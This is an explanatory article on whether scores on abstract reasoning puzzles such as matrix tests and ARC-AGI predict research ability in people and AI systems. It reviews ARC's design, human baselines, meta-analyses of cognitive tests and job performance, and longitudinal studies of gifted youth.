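# Do abstract reasoning puzzle scores predict research ability in people and AI systems?

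## What the puzzles measure and what it would take for them to predict research

In an abstract reasoning puzzle, the solver has to work out an unstated rule from a few examples, with little need for learned knowledge. Psychologists have given people such puzzles since the 1930s, mostly as matrix tests, in which one picture is missing from a patterned grid. Since 2019, AI researchers have had a similar test for machines, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Many people read scores on both kinds of test as signs of a general ability that would also show in work the tests don't cover. One example is research, which involves choosing a worthwhile question, finding a way to answer it, carrying out the work and judging the result.

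Abstract reasoning puzzles are attractive mainly because they are quick to give. The advanced form of the best-known matrix test has 36 items and took thirty minutes in *Development and Validation of a Game-Based Assessment for Complex Problem Solving*, a study of Beijing students. *Choosing Complexity* (2026), an economics experiment, used only eleven items. Research ability takes years to observe, and even then luck and colleagues affect a person's record. The wait is shorter with AI systems, but developers replace their models within months, so a quick indicator is even more useful. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning program in the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden tasks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the best model solved more than 96% of the tasks in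 that version of the benchmark. Has AI come that much closer to doing research?

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark and its competitions, encourages people to connect puzzle scores with research ability. Its *ARC-AGI Series* describes the ability to acquire skills and reason generally as a prerequisite of an intelligence that could accelerate innovation. If this is true, a system needs that ability to do research, but it could have the ability and still be unable to do research.

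### Two puzzles, step by step

A matrix puzzle might have three rows and three columns. The top row holds a circle with one dot inside it, a square with two dots and a triangle with three. The middle row holds a square with one dot, a triangle with two and a circle with three. The bottom row holds a triangle with one dot, a circle with two and a blank. The solver chooses which of eight pictures below the matrix belongs in the blank.

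The solver first has to notice that the shapes and the dots follow separate rules. The number of dots goes up by one from left to right, so the blank needs three. Every row contains each shape once, and the bottom row lacks a square, so the answer is a square with three dots. Good wrong options include a triangle with three dots and a square with two, to catch people who found only one rule. Harder items use more rules or make it less obvious which features go together.

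An ARC task gives less help. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, usually about three, each showing an input and the output that a rule produces from it. The solver then gets a new input and has to draw the output from scratch, with no options to choose from. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 of these tasks to 260 people. In one task, the inputs contain patches of colored tiles, and the outputs are the same except that some of the patches have turned green.

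A solver might first guess that one particular color turns green, then drop that idea after finding a patch of that color that didn't change. The next guess might be that only single tiles turn green, but a patch of two does too. The actual rule is that any connected group of fewer than three tiles of one color turns green. The solver then has to apply the rule to the new grid, and a single wrong tile means failure.

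People who fail such tasks rarely fail at random. In this one, two wrong answers recurred. In another, which required completing a rotated pattern, 54 people drew the correct grid at the first attempt, while 71 submitted one of three popular wrong ones. Those 71 people had correctly applied a rule that the examples did not support. Ahn and colleagues also found that tasks with more complex rules were harder, whereas grid size and the number of colors made no detectable difference, as one would expect if the difficulty lies in finding the rule rather than drawing the grid.

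### Fluid intelligence and the general factor

Psychologists use matrix tests mainly to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. They usually pair it with crystallized intelligence, which covers what a person has already learned, such as vocabulary.

The two are less separate than their names suggest. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. From many people's scores on many tests, a statistician can extract a single dimension, called the general factor, that accounts for much of this tendency. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on any given test. What explains it is less clear. According to *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood*, the dominant account is that it reflects a real underlying ability,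 which might itself be explained by working memory, processing speed, or skill at breaking problems into manageable parts. The matrix item above required that last skill, because the solver had to treat the dots and the shapes separately.

The general factor is the main reason to expect abstract puzzles to predict research ability, so it matters how well matrix tests measure it. *Choosing Complexity* gives the standard view that matrix reasoning is a leading measure of cognitive ability and correlates strongly with the general factor. In 2015, the psychologist Gilles Gignac used three large samples to test whether Raven's matrices, the original test of this type, is an almost pure measure of the general factor, as some psychologists have treated it. He estimated that Raven's shares about half of its variance (the spread of scores between people) with the general factor and another tenth with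 a narrower factor for fluid reasoning. About a quarter was reliable but specific to the test, and reflected skill at Raven's matrices and nothing else he could identify.

Half the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. That is good, but other tests do equally well, and Gignac advised researchers who want to measure the general factor to use several tests together. Another quarter of the variance is specific to the test, so that part of the score could go up without anything else going up.

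### What ARC holds fixed

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected that AI researchers kept measuring skill at tasks they knew in advance. Developers can produce that kind of skill with unlimited training data or by building in their own knowledge of the task, and the resulting program may play superb chess but be unable to learn anything else. Chollet proposed to define intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed.

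He also gave a formula. Leaving out some averaging over possible courses of training, each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the intelligence of the system is the average of this over some range of tasks. Value is the importance that people attach to the task. The other terms, skill apart, share one currency, the length of computer programs. Write H(S) for the length of the shortest program that produces a solution S, and H(S | T) for the length of the shortest program that produces S when T comes for free. Priors are the fraction of H(S) that the system already covers before training. Experience is the relevant new information that it receives on the way, as a fraction of the same length. Generalization difficulty is H(S | T) ÷ H(S), where T is the starting system together with the simplest program that handles the training examples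 perfectly. If that simplest program also solves the test, the difficulty is zero.

In Chollet's view, generalization means being ready for cases that the examples did not settle. He illustrates this with a learner that gets two points on a line, one at −0.75 labeled "false" and one at 0.15 labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true, but that rule fails when a third point arrives at −0.1 with the label "true". A learner that had stored the first two points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right, though it would have needed a longer program.

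Nobody can compute these lengths in general, so nobody can calculate the formula for a real system. ARC is instead meant to hold the denominator fixed and count successes. To fix the priors, Chollet designed the tasks to require no language or learned symbols, only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge. Children have this knowledge very early, and it consists of small numbers, basic geometry, and the understanding that objects hold together and persist and that agents pursue goals. To fix experience, he gave each task its own rule and only a few examples. The official scores come from hidden tasks, so that developers cannot solve them first and build in the answers. If this holds, a person or system that solves more tasks is turning the same small amount of information into more skill.

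*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, questions whether the broad everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it concedes that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet would not object much, since he offered his definition as one useful definition among many. A more practical worry is whether the factors the definition holds fixed stay fixed in testing. Chollet and colleagues later reviewed the entries to the 2020 competition and found that the entries had together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly by variations on brute-force search through possible programs. A high score on those tasks could therefore reflect computing power instead of efficient learning.

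There are now three generations of the benchmark:

- **ARC-AGI-1** (2019) consists of 1,000 grid tasks of the kind described above, many of which turn on a single rule.
- **ARC-AGI-2** (2025) keeps the grids but combines several interacting rules, or steps that each depend on the one before.
- **ARC-AGI-3** (2026) replaces the grids with interactive games without instructions, 135 of them according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

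In the first two, a solver now gets two attempts at each test input, down from three in 2019, and only an exactly correct grid counts.

### The parts of research that a puzzle exercises

Researchers have to choose which question to study, whereas a puzzle's designer has already picked the problem, made sure it has an answer and removed everything irrelevant. Plenty of disappointing research soundly answers questions that were not worth asking, and a matrix puzzle score gives no direct evidence of whether someone would avoid that mistake.

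The puzzles and research overlap most in forming hypotheses. The solver of the green-tile task proposes a rule, finds an example that contradicts it and proposes another, much as scientists do with data. But the solver's hypotheses are about colors, counts and positions, which are all visible. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) raises the objection that a vast part of human reasoning concerns categories and entities that nobody can perceive directly and that people can hardly handle without language. Genes and inflation are examples. ARC deliberately excludes such reasoning to keep out learned knowledge, which research depends on.

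The puzzles hardly measure the ability to design and run tests. The solver gets all the evidence at the start and cannot ask for another example to help decide between two possible rules. Chollet listed this among ARC's weaknesses in 2019 and suggested a version in which the solver could request new inputs, propose answers and get feedback until the answers were reliably right. ARC-AGI-3 goes partway towards this, because a player has to act to learn anything.

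The puzzles test only part of the skill of judging results. Checking a candidate rule against every example takes judgment, and the people who drew the popular wrong grids did too little of this checking. But solvers know that a correct rule exists, and a grader tells them at once whether their answer is right. A researcher with a surprising measurement has no such grader, and has to consider that the instrument may be broken, the effect may be noise or the question may have made no sense.

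Research can also require months of persistence, which puzzles that typically take minutes or less don't test. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task.

The puzzles overlap little with research, but their scores could still predict research ability. A test can predict performance in an activity it does not resemble, such as a job that involves no matrix puzzles, if both depend on a common ability. In people, the general factor may be that common ability. But it is inferred from how human abilities correlate, and the abilities of AI systems may not correlate in the same way.

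In 2019 Chollet argued that an AI system with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He cited as support the finding that people's scores on similar tests predict success across cognitive tasks generally. He called his claims "highly speculative" and compared them with the hopes of Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, who had expected in 1973 that progress in computer chess would bring progress on broad abilities. By January 2025 Chollet was claiming even less for ARC-AGI-1. In a remark reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he wrote that passing it shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but reveals rather little about how intelligent the system is.

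### What would count as prediction

Psychologists measure how well a test predicts an outcome by calculating the correlation between them. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The outcome the test is meant to predict, such as papers published or a supervisor's rating, is called the criterion, and its correlation with the test score is called the validity coefficient.

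A correlation coefficient describes how one test relates to one outcome, so a puzzle's validity depends on which outcome is measured. In the study of Beijing students, planning scores from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, correlated 0.32 with a measure of how well students applied knowledge, but did not correlate significantly with a measure of how well they acquired it. The square of 0.32 is about 0.1, so planning scores and knowledge application had only about a tenth of their variance in common.

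Construct validity, by contrast, is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. A score can predict well without it, as a child's postcode predicts exam results without measuring any ability. A score with construct validity can also predict badly if the outcome depends mostly on other things. The brute-force programs of 2020 cast doubt on ARC's construct validity. Whether people or systems with high scores do better research is a question of prediction, which a validity coefficient measures.

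Suppose that a matrix test correlates 0.7 with the general factor, as Gignac's estimate implies, and that the general factor correlates 0.4 (an invented figure) with some measure of research output. If the general factor is the only link between them, the test will correlate 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 with output and explain about 8% of the variance in it. A correlation of that size could help someone hiring from a large pool of applicants, but it would be a poor basis for judging one person. The observed correlation may be even lower if everyone in the sample scores within a narrow band, an effect known as range restriction.

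The discussion so far concerns whether, at a given time, higher scorers do better research. Whether research ability rises as scores rise from year to year is a separate question. People easily confuse the two, but the answer to one doesn't imply the answer to the other. Among seven-year-olds, height is a poor guide to vocabulary, yet both increase for years in any one child. Conversely, exam marks may rank a class quite accurately by knowledge of the subject, but if a teacher then drills the class on past papers, the marks can jump while the knowledge stays about the same.

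A puzzle score depends partly on the general factor and partly on whatever is specific to the puzzle. If differences between people at one moment come largely from the general factor, while a rise over the years comes largely from the puzzle-specific part, the test ranks people well but misleads about progress. Correlations over time can also mislead, because any two things that rise over the same period will correlate across it. The puzzle scores of AI systems have risen since 2020, and so has nearly everything else about those systems, so a high correlation over time is easy to find but hard to interpret.

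### How people do on ARC

People differ in their ARC scores, which is the least we should expect if the scores measure a human ability that matters for research. The largest study of ARC-AGI-1, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues at New York University, 2024), recruited 1,729 online workers, gave most of them five tasks each and allowed three attempts per task. On average, people solved 76.2% of the 400 training tasks and 64.2% of the 400 public evaluation tasks, which are harder. (Vahdati and colleagues misreport the evaluation figure as 77%.) Because many workers dropped out partway, *H-ARC* also gives a range of 55.9% to 68.9% for the evaluation tasks. An earlier study, *Fast and flexible* (2021), found an average accuracy of 83.8%, but it tested 95 people on only 40 of the training tasks.

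The foundation's own figures for people are much higher, because they measure something else. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that two people tried the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%, but two people are too few to represent people in general. The foundation's 100% figure for ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people solved each task, not that anyone solved them all. The online workers did almost as well on ARC-AGI-1 if a task counts as solved when at least one of the ten or so people who tried it got the answer, which happened for 790 of the 800 tasks.

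The 100% comes from a study of 407 people, who were tested in person in 90-minute sessions. They succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, including attempts at tasks the foundation later discarded. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, estimates that the average person would score 53% or lower on the 120 tasks the foundation uses to score commercial AI models. Nine or ten people tried each of these tasks, and on average about 4.8 solved it. The estimate is rough because the number of solvers was read off a chart. It may also understate people's ability because, as the post points out, participants earned $5 for each task they solved and had a fixed amount of time, so it made sense to abandon the hard ones.

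Individual scores vary widely. In the larger of the two experiments by Ahn and colleagues, they ranged from 13.7% to 100%, with a mean of 80.1%. Five tasks per person, the number used at New York University, are too few to rank people reliably, but 75 would be a reasonable start.

It is still unclear what the spread in scores reflects. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relation between their 407 participants' scores and their self-reported occupation, industry, technical experience, or background in programming or mathematics. They take this as a sign that ARC-AGI-2 measures general problem solving and not specialist knowledge. That may be right, but the result fits poorly with the view that links ARC to research ability. Scores on tests of the general factor usually correlate with schooling and occupation, so we might expect a good measure of it to do so too, at least slightly. Self-reports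 are crude, and participants attempted only about 33 items on average, so the null result is weak evidence either way.

A simple, direct test would be to give a few hundred people both ARC tasks and a matrix test and, if some of them are scientists, to look at their work as well. No published study appears to have done either. In 2019 Chollet wrote of ARC that "test validity is not established" and called for large statistical studies on people. In May 2026, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* still called it unclear which abilities ARC measures and how strongly its scores correlate with broader measures of intelligence, and said the scores might partly reflect visual and spatial ability. The evidence on prediction in people therefore has to come from older tests, which psychologists have compared with performance at work for about a century.

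## Cognitive tests and job performance

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published the best-known estimate of the correlation between tests of general cognitive ability and overall job performance, 0.51. In 2022 Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens reanalyzed the twentieth-century evidence and estimated the correlation at 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) on which Sackett also worked, used only data from this century. Its estimate, based on 153 samples with 40,740 people in all, was 0.22.

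These figures are easier to grasp as odds. Assume that test scores and job performance each follow a bell curve and are related along a straight line. The chance that someone in the top half on the test is also in the top half on the job is then

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. A worthless test (r = 0) gives 50% and a perfect one gives 100%. Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51 gives 67%, the 2022 figure gives 60% and the newest gives 57%. So even on the highest estimate a third of the high scorers end up in the bottom half at work, and on the lowest the test beats a coin toss by seven percentage points.

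### From observed to corrected correlations

All three figures are estimates rather than directly observed correlations. In the studies from this century, the average observed correlation was 0.16, and statistical corrections for unreliable measures of performance and for range restriction raised it to 0.22.

In most of the studies the criterion is a supervisor's rating, and supervisors disagree. When two of them rate the same employees, their ratings typically correlate at about 0.6 or less, a figure that psychologists call interrater reliability. Suppose that each rating consists of the employee's actual performance plus an error peculiar to the rater. The errors have nothing to do with the test, so they dilute its correlation with the ratings. Dividing by the square root of the reliability reverses the dilution:

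corrected r = observed r ÷ √reliability

The 2022 paper used a reliability of 0.60. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.16 by the square root of 0.60 (0.775) gives 0.21, so unreliable ratings can explain nearly all of the difference between 0.16 and 0.22. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites average reliabilities of 0.61 for nonmanagerial jobs and 0.46 for managerial ones, so the correction is larger for managers. The correction deals only with errors on which raters differ. If every supervisor in a firm overrates cheerful people, the correction won't remove that bias, because their ratings will agree.

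Range restriction arises because employers want to know how well a test predicts performance among applicants, but they have performance records only for the people they hired. If hiring removed most of the low scorers, the remaining scores are similar, and the employees' performance differs mainly for other reasons.

Take a test that correlates 0.31 with performance among all applicants, and measure both in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. An applicant who is one unit higher on the test is then, on average, 0.31 units higher in performance. The test accounts for 0.31² = 0.096 of the variance in performance and everything else for the other 0.904. Now suppose that the scores of the people hired spread half as widely. A given difference in scores still goes with the same difference in performance, but the differences in scores are half as large. The test now contributes only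 0.155² = 0.024, while everything else still contributes 0.904. Among employees, the correlation is 0.155 ÷ √(0.024 + 0.904), or about 0.16. In general, if u is the spread among employees divided by the spread among applicants,

restricted r = u × r ÷ √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Psychologists estimate the full correlation from the restricted one using the same formula, with 1/u in place of u. This version applies when employers chose people by test scores alone, which almost never happens. Versions for selection by interviews, qualifications or a mixture of criteria require more information or stronger assumptions.

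An observed correlation of 0.16 could therefore reflect a weak relation, or a moderate one that looks weaker because the people studied had a narrow range of scores. We can't tell which from the correlation alone, and most of the dispute over 0.51 is about this question.

### The argument over range restriction

Most studies don't report how widely the applicants' scores spread, so psychologists could rarely correct each study individually. They usually took the average restriction from the studies that did report it and applied it to all of them. Sackett and colleagues object that the reporting studies are unrepresentative. Those are generally predictive studies, in which applicants take the test and the employer records their performance later. About 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses are concurrent, which means the people tested already work for the firm and were hired on some other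 basis. Hiring narrowed their scores only to the extent that this other basis correlates with the test.

Range restriction can be slight. If a firm hires the top half of its applicants by a method that correlates 0.5 with the test, the spread of test scores among those hired is about 92% of the spread among all applicants. Sackett and colleagues regard 0.5 as roughly the high end for firms that selected on something other than the test. When the spread among applicants is unknown, they would rather make no correction than one that may be far too large. Their estimate of 0.31 for the correlation between cognitive tests and job performance therefore corrects for unreliable ratings but not for range restriction.

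Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, replied that severe restriction is more common than this. They argue that hiring methods can overlap heavily with a cognitive test, and that accepting 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme. With a correlation of 0.9 between hiring method and test, and 30% of applicants accepted, the spread of test scores among those hired is about 64% of the spread among all applicants. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, answered that they favor correcting whenever the information exists, but that such settings are too uncommon to make up most of the studies.

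Employers can also select for ability without testing it. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, points out that they ask for degrees and hold interviews, both of which correlate with ability, and that people tend to move into jobs that suit their abilities. Kulikowski also objects to comparing 0.51 with 0.31, because Schmidt and Hunter's figure was for jobs of medium complexity and the 2022 figure mixes jobs of all complexity levels.

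Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) raise a more specific objection in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, and it is the hardest to answer. About 88% of the studies behind the 0.31 used the General Aptitude Test Battery, which US employment offices gave to jobseekers. Its manual lists the spread of scores in every sample, so Hunter could calculate a correction directly instead of borrowing one from unrepresentative studies. He found that the spread in the samples was, on average, 0.67 times the spread in the working population. Sackett's team set this figure aside because they thought it implausibly low for concurrent studies. Ones and Viswesvaran argue that doing so favors a hypothesis over the data.

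Other analyses of the same battery have produced different ratios. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, which drew on 467 of the original technical reports, reports average ratios between 0.68 and 0.78 for studies that used supervisors' ratings, and cites another team's estimate of 0.88. Applied to 0.31, the formula above gives 0.35 for a ratio of 0.88, 0.40 for 0.75 and 0.44 for Hunter's 0.67. Making no correction therefore seems to produce an underestimate for the old data, at least if the working population is the right comparison.

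In 1989, a National Academy of Sciences panel doubted that this was the right comparison, since the people who apply for one kind of job are not a cross-section of the workforce. Sackett himself later found, with Daniel Ostgaard, that applicants' scores varied on average only about 10% less than national norms, which supported Hunter's case. But Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, compared four waves of data and found that applicants within an occupation have become more alike in ability, which they attribute to rising education. Employers now use degrees as a filter, so much of the selection happens before anyone applies. According to Steel and Fariborzi, range corrections are now minimal in about 75% of cases. The validities have also dropped steeply. In their most extreme comparison, the share of variance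 in performance explained by test scores fell from 42.3% to 2.6%, equivalent to a drop in correlation from about 0.65 to 0.16.

Much of the disagreement is about which group the prediction is for. A correlation near 0.2 is the better guide for graduates applying for the same job today. The figure is probably higher for the working population as a whole, perhaps around 0.4, because schools and employers have already sorted people before they apply for the same job. Similarly, a low correlation among people with doctorates could mean that ability is irrelevant to research, but it could equally mean that nearly everyone without enough ability had already left.

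It is still unclear whether the studies published since 2000 are representative. Ones and Viswesvaran suspect they are not, because by then there was near consensus on the value of cognitive tests, so studies were more likely to be published if they had contrary results or promoted a rival test. This is possible, but they offer no evidence for it. It is also unclear how to correct estimates when employers selected people on things that nobody measured. The highest published estimates, up to 0.74 for professional and managerial jobs, depend on a method called Case IV. *Revisiting Case IV* objects that this method makes an untestable assumption that whatever else employers considered has no independent connection with performance. That seems unlikely, since employers often use interviews and references, which probably have some connection with performance. The critics have not changed their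 position, and in September 2025 six of them published a joint defense of cognitive tests, *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

### Supervisors' ratings and other criteria

Problems with job performance ratings may lower the correlations more than range restriction does. In *Rumors of general mental ability’s demise are the next red herring*, another of the 2023 commentaries, Cucina and Hayes argue that supervisors often see little of the work and let social considerations affect their judgment. Across six studies with 2,991 people, ratings correlated only 0.197 with scores on work simulations, in which employees carry out or describe the tasks of the job. When two measures of job performance agree so poorly, a test can predict both well only if it picks up quite different things in each.

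The validity of the General Aptitude Test Battery varies with the outcome it is used to predict. For jobs of medium complexity, the recalculation from the technical reports gives corrected validities of 0.37 for production records, 0.44 for supervisors' ratings, 0.55 for work samples and 0.64 for grades in training. The figures for production records and work samples come from fewer than ten studies each, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, the abilities the battery tests seem to predict what people learn and what they can do in a trial better than how much they produce.

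Military data show the same pattern. Cucina and Hayes report that in Project A, a large US Army study from the 1980s, general ability correlated 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers but 0.63 with technical proficiency, both corrected for range restriction. The proficiency score included written knowledge tests, which probably inflated the second correlation, since people who do well on one written test tend to do well on another.

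Sackett and colleagues instead attribute the low correlation with ratings partly to the nature of work rather than to error in the ratings. A soldier who repairs a radio in front of an examiner with a checklist is probably trying hard, so the score reflects maximum performance. Performance over months also depends on effort, and overall ratings may include helpfulness and teamwork, none of which a cognitive test measures directly. Cucina and Hayes doubt that the simulations elicit maximum effort, since participants often know that the results are for research only.

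Both sides have a point when it comes to predicting research performance. Ratings are a poor measure of whether someone's analysis is correct, but research also takes persistence, which an hour of observation does not show. Published output, the usual criterion in studies of scientists, has different faults.

### Mixed batteries and puzzles alone

Almost none of the figures so far come from abstract reasoning puzzles alone. The general score of the General Aptitude Test Battery combines vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial tests, and other tests used by employers are often similar mixtures. Matrix tests share only about half their variance with the general factor, so a mixed battery's correlation with job performance may not apply to them.

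Cucina and Hayes give separate results for nonverbal reasoning tests, the category closest to matrix puzzles. In 11 studies with 1,939 people, these tests had an observed correlation of 0.107 with supervisors' ratings, or 0.17 after both corrections (about 55% on the scale of odds used above). With the same corrections, the correlation was 0.31 for quantitative reasoning tests and 0.23 for verbal ones. Nonverbal tests correlated much more strongly with performance in work simulations, at 0.318 observed and 0.43 corrected (about 64%), but the quantitative and verbal tests again had higher correlations.

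Puzzles predict job performance less well on average than tests with words or numbers in them, but these averages come from different sets of studies, some of them small, so differences in jobs and raters may account for the gap. Kostal (2019), in *Human Cognitive Abilities*, assembled a far larger collection, with 2,356 samples and almost three million people, and found no major difference in validity between fluid abilities, which matrix tests measure, and crystallized ones. Earlier work had favored crystallized abilities. Neither data set suggests that puzzles predict performance better than a mixed battery does.

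### More complex jobs

Research is complex work, and cognitive tests predict performance better in complex jobs. Ones and Viswesvaran summarize the results for the General Aptitude Test Battery as follows, with supervisors' ratings as the usual measure of performance:

| Type of job | Studies | Observed correlation | Corrected, assuming selection on the test alone | Corrected by Case IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
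| Professional and managerial | 36 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Setting up complex machinery and similar work | 17 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Technical and skilled | 151 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Semiskilled | 201 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Unskilled | 20 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

The observed correlations already show the trend, so it does not depend on the choice of correction. A natural explanation is that complex jobs require more reasoning and learning, while most people can soon do everything a simple job requires. If so, we might expect the correlation for research to be as high as for the most complex jobs in the table, or higher.

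The trend may flatten for the most complex jobs. In the recalculation from the technical reports, which sorts jobs into three levels of complexity, the observed correlations between test scores and ratings are 0.20, 0.27 and 0.28 from the lowest level to the highest. Part of this flattening may be an artifact, because people in the most complex jobs have a narrower spread of scores and their supervisors agree less about how well they do. Sackett and colleagues cite average reliabilities for ratings of 0.48 in highly complex jobs and 0.60 in simple ones. Corrections raise the three correlations to 0.34, 0.44 and 0.50.

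The larger problem is that few of these studies covered jobs comparable to research. Cucina and Hayes reviewed the jobs and found that only 4% of the studies concerned work requiring a college or advanced degree. Applying the trend to scientists means extrapolating from machine setters and office managers of the 1950s to 1980s.

Cucina and Hayes point out that the fall in validity since then also fits poorly with the trend, because jobs in the United States have generally become more complex and the coefficients should have gone up. Sackett's group suggested in a conference paper that more jobs now depend on teams, which makes performance broader than it was in a factory. Steel and Fariborzi's account, that education has made applicants more alike, would also explain the fall, and has the advantage of being based on measured changes in the spread of scores. On either account, the test can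 get worse at telling applicants apart even as the job becomes more demanding.

### Tests built from the job itself

Cognitive tests also lost their place near the top of the rankings once the corrections had shrunk. Sackett and colleagues rank structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions, first with a validity of 0.42. These are followed by tests of job knowledge (0.40), questionnaires about past experience that are scored by which answers went with good performance (0.38), work samples (0.33), and cognitive tests (0.31). The later estimate of 0.23, from the conference version of the new meta-analysis, moves cognitive tests from fifth place to twelfth.

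Personnel psychologists distinguish between signs and samples. A sign, such as a high score on a matrix test, is evidence of an underlying trait that should help with the job. A sample, such as an hour of programming, is a piece of the job or something close to it. A sample draws on the same mixture of knowledge, skill and habit as the job, including parts that nobody has identified. A sign reflects only one trait, so it predicts job performance less well the more other factors matter.

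Hough and Oswald, in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, argue more generally that validity is higher the more closely a test's content matches the content of the criterion. They cite a study in which a test of judgment in dealing with people predicted performance at medical schools that emphasized patient care, but not at those that emphasized basic science. Even within cognitive testing, Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, found that narrow abilities only loosely related to general ability add substantially to the prediction of task performance. But Hough and Oswald acknowledge that, in Nye and colleagues' data, matching a narrow ability to the job tasks that seem to need it made little difference, possibly because performance ratings are too broad to reflect the match.

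Scores on tests of job content also correlate with general ability. Cucina and Hayes calculate an average correlation of 0.50 between general ability and job knowledge, so an employer who replaces the cognitive test with a knowledge test is still partly selecting on ability. That would explain why the cognitive test adds so little once other information is available. Sackett and colleagues find that removing the cognitive test from a combination of six hiring methods lowers the combined validity from 0.61 to 0.56. On the older estimates, the drop was from 0.66 to 0.46.

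Validities vary widely around these averages. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the middle 80% runs from 0.18 to 0.66 for structured interviews and from about 0.13 to 0.49 for cognitive tests, so a well-chosen cognitive test can easily predict performance better than a badly designed interview. Work samples and knowledge tests also suit only candidates who have some experience of the job. For people who have never done research, the best evidence may be a general test or a record of how well they have learned other things.

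## Test scores and later achievement in science and invention

Few of the studies of job performance concerned work that requires a degree, and most relied on supervisors' ratings. Studies of scientists and inventors can use doctorates, publications and patents instead. These take decades to appear, so researchers have to test many young people and then wait. The best-known project of this kind is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes the project's plan to follow more than 5,000 people in five groups for 50 years.

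### Thirteen-year-olds in the top 1%

Four of the five groups entered the study through talent searches in seventh grade, when the children were about 12 or 13. The fifth consists of graduate students in science. The children took the SAT, a college admission test with mathematics and verbal parts that is meant for students about four years older. David Lubinski, who directs the study with Camilla Benbow, explains in Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) that the SAT separates the most able students well at 13 but barely does so in high school, when they all score near the top. At 13, a mathematics score of 500 out of 800 put a child in the top 1 in 200, and a score of 700 put a child in the top 1 in 10,000.

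The mathematics part requires arithmetic and some algebra, so it is not an abstract reasoning puzzle. Children who have not been taught the material must work out more of it for themselves, but the test is still closer to employers' quantitative tests than to a matrix puzzle.

*Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) followed 1,243 boys and 732 girls with scores in the top 1% until about age 33. It tested whether score differences within that 1% predicted doctorates, income, patents and tenure at the 50 highest-ranked American universities. In 2007, Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow published a 25-year follow-up of 2,409 participants that separated level of ability (the sum of the two SAT scores) from tilt (the difference between them). Level helped predict whether people achieved something notable, and tilt helped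 predict the field. Patents were more common among those stronger in mathematics, and novels among those stronger verbally.

*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021), a later review by the study's directors, divides more than 2,300 participants into quarters by their combined scores at age 13. Over 25 years later, the top quarter were more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a scientific publication, a patent or a very high income. Even the bottom quarter did far better than the general population. The quarters differ widely in ability because the top 1% covers more than a third of the whole range of ability.

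The rates are highest for the most extreme scorers. Lubinski and Benbow's review includes 320 people from SMPY and 259 from a similar program at Duke University, all of whom scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on one part of the SAT by age 13:

| Outcome about three decades later | General population | Duke group | SMPY group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | under 2% | 37% | 44% |
| At least one patent | 1% | 9% | 15% |
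| At least one peer-reviewed publication | under 1% in science, under 1% in literary fields | 39% | 24% |

These comparisons make the test look somewhat more predictive than it is. Talent searches attract children whose parents and teachers take an interest in their schooling, and boys are overrepresented among the highest scorers in mathematics. Men hold most patents, so a group with many men would have more patents than the general population even if the test predicted nothing. Although the two groups met the same cutoff, 39% of one and 24% of the other had published. The difference might come from the region, the age at follow-up or how the researchers looked for publications.

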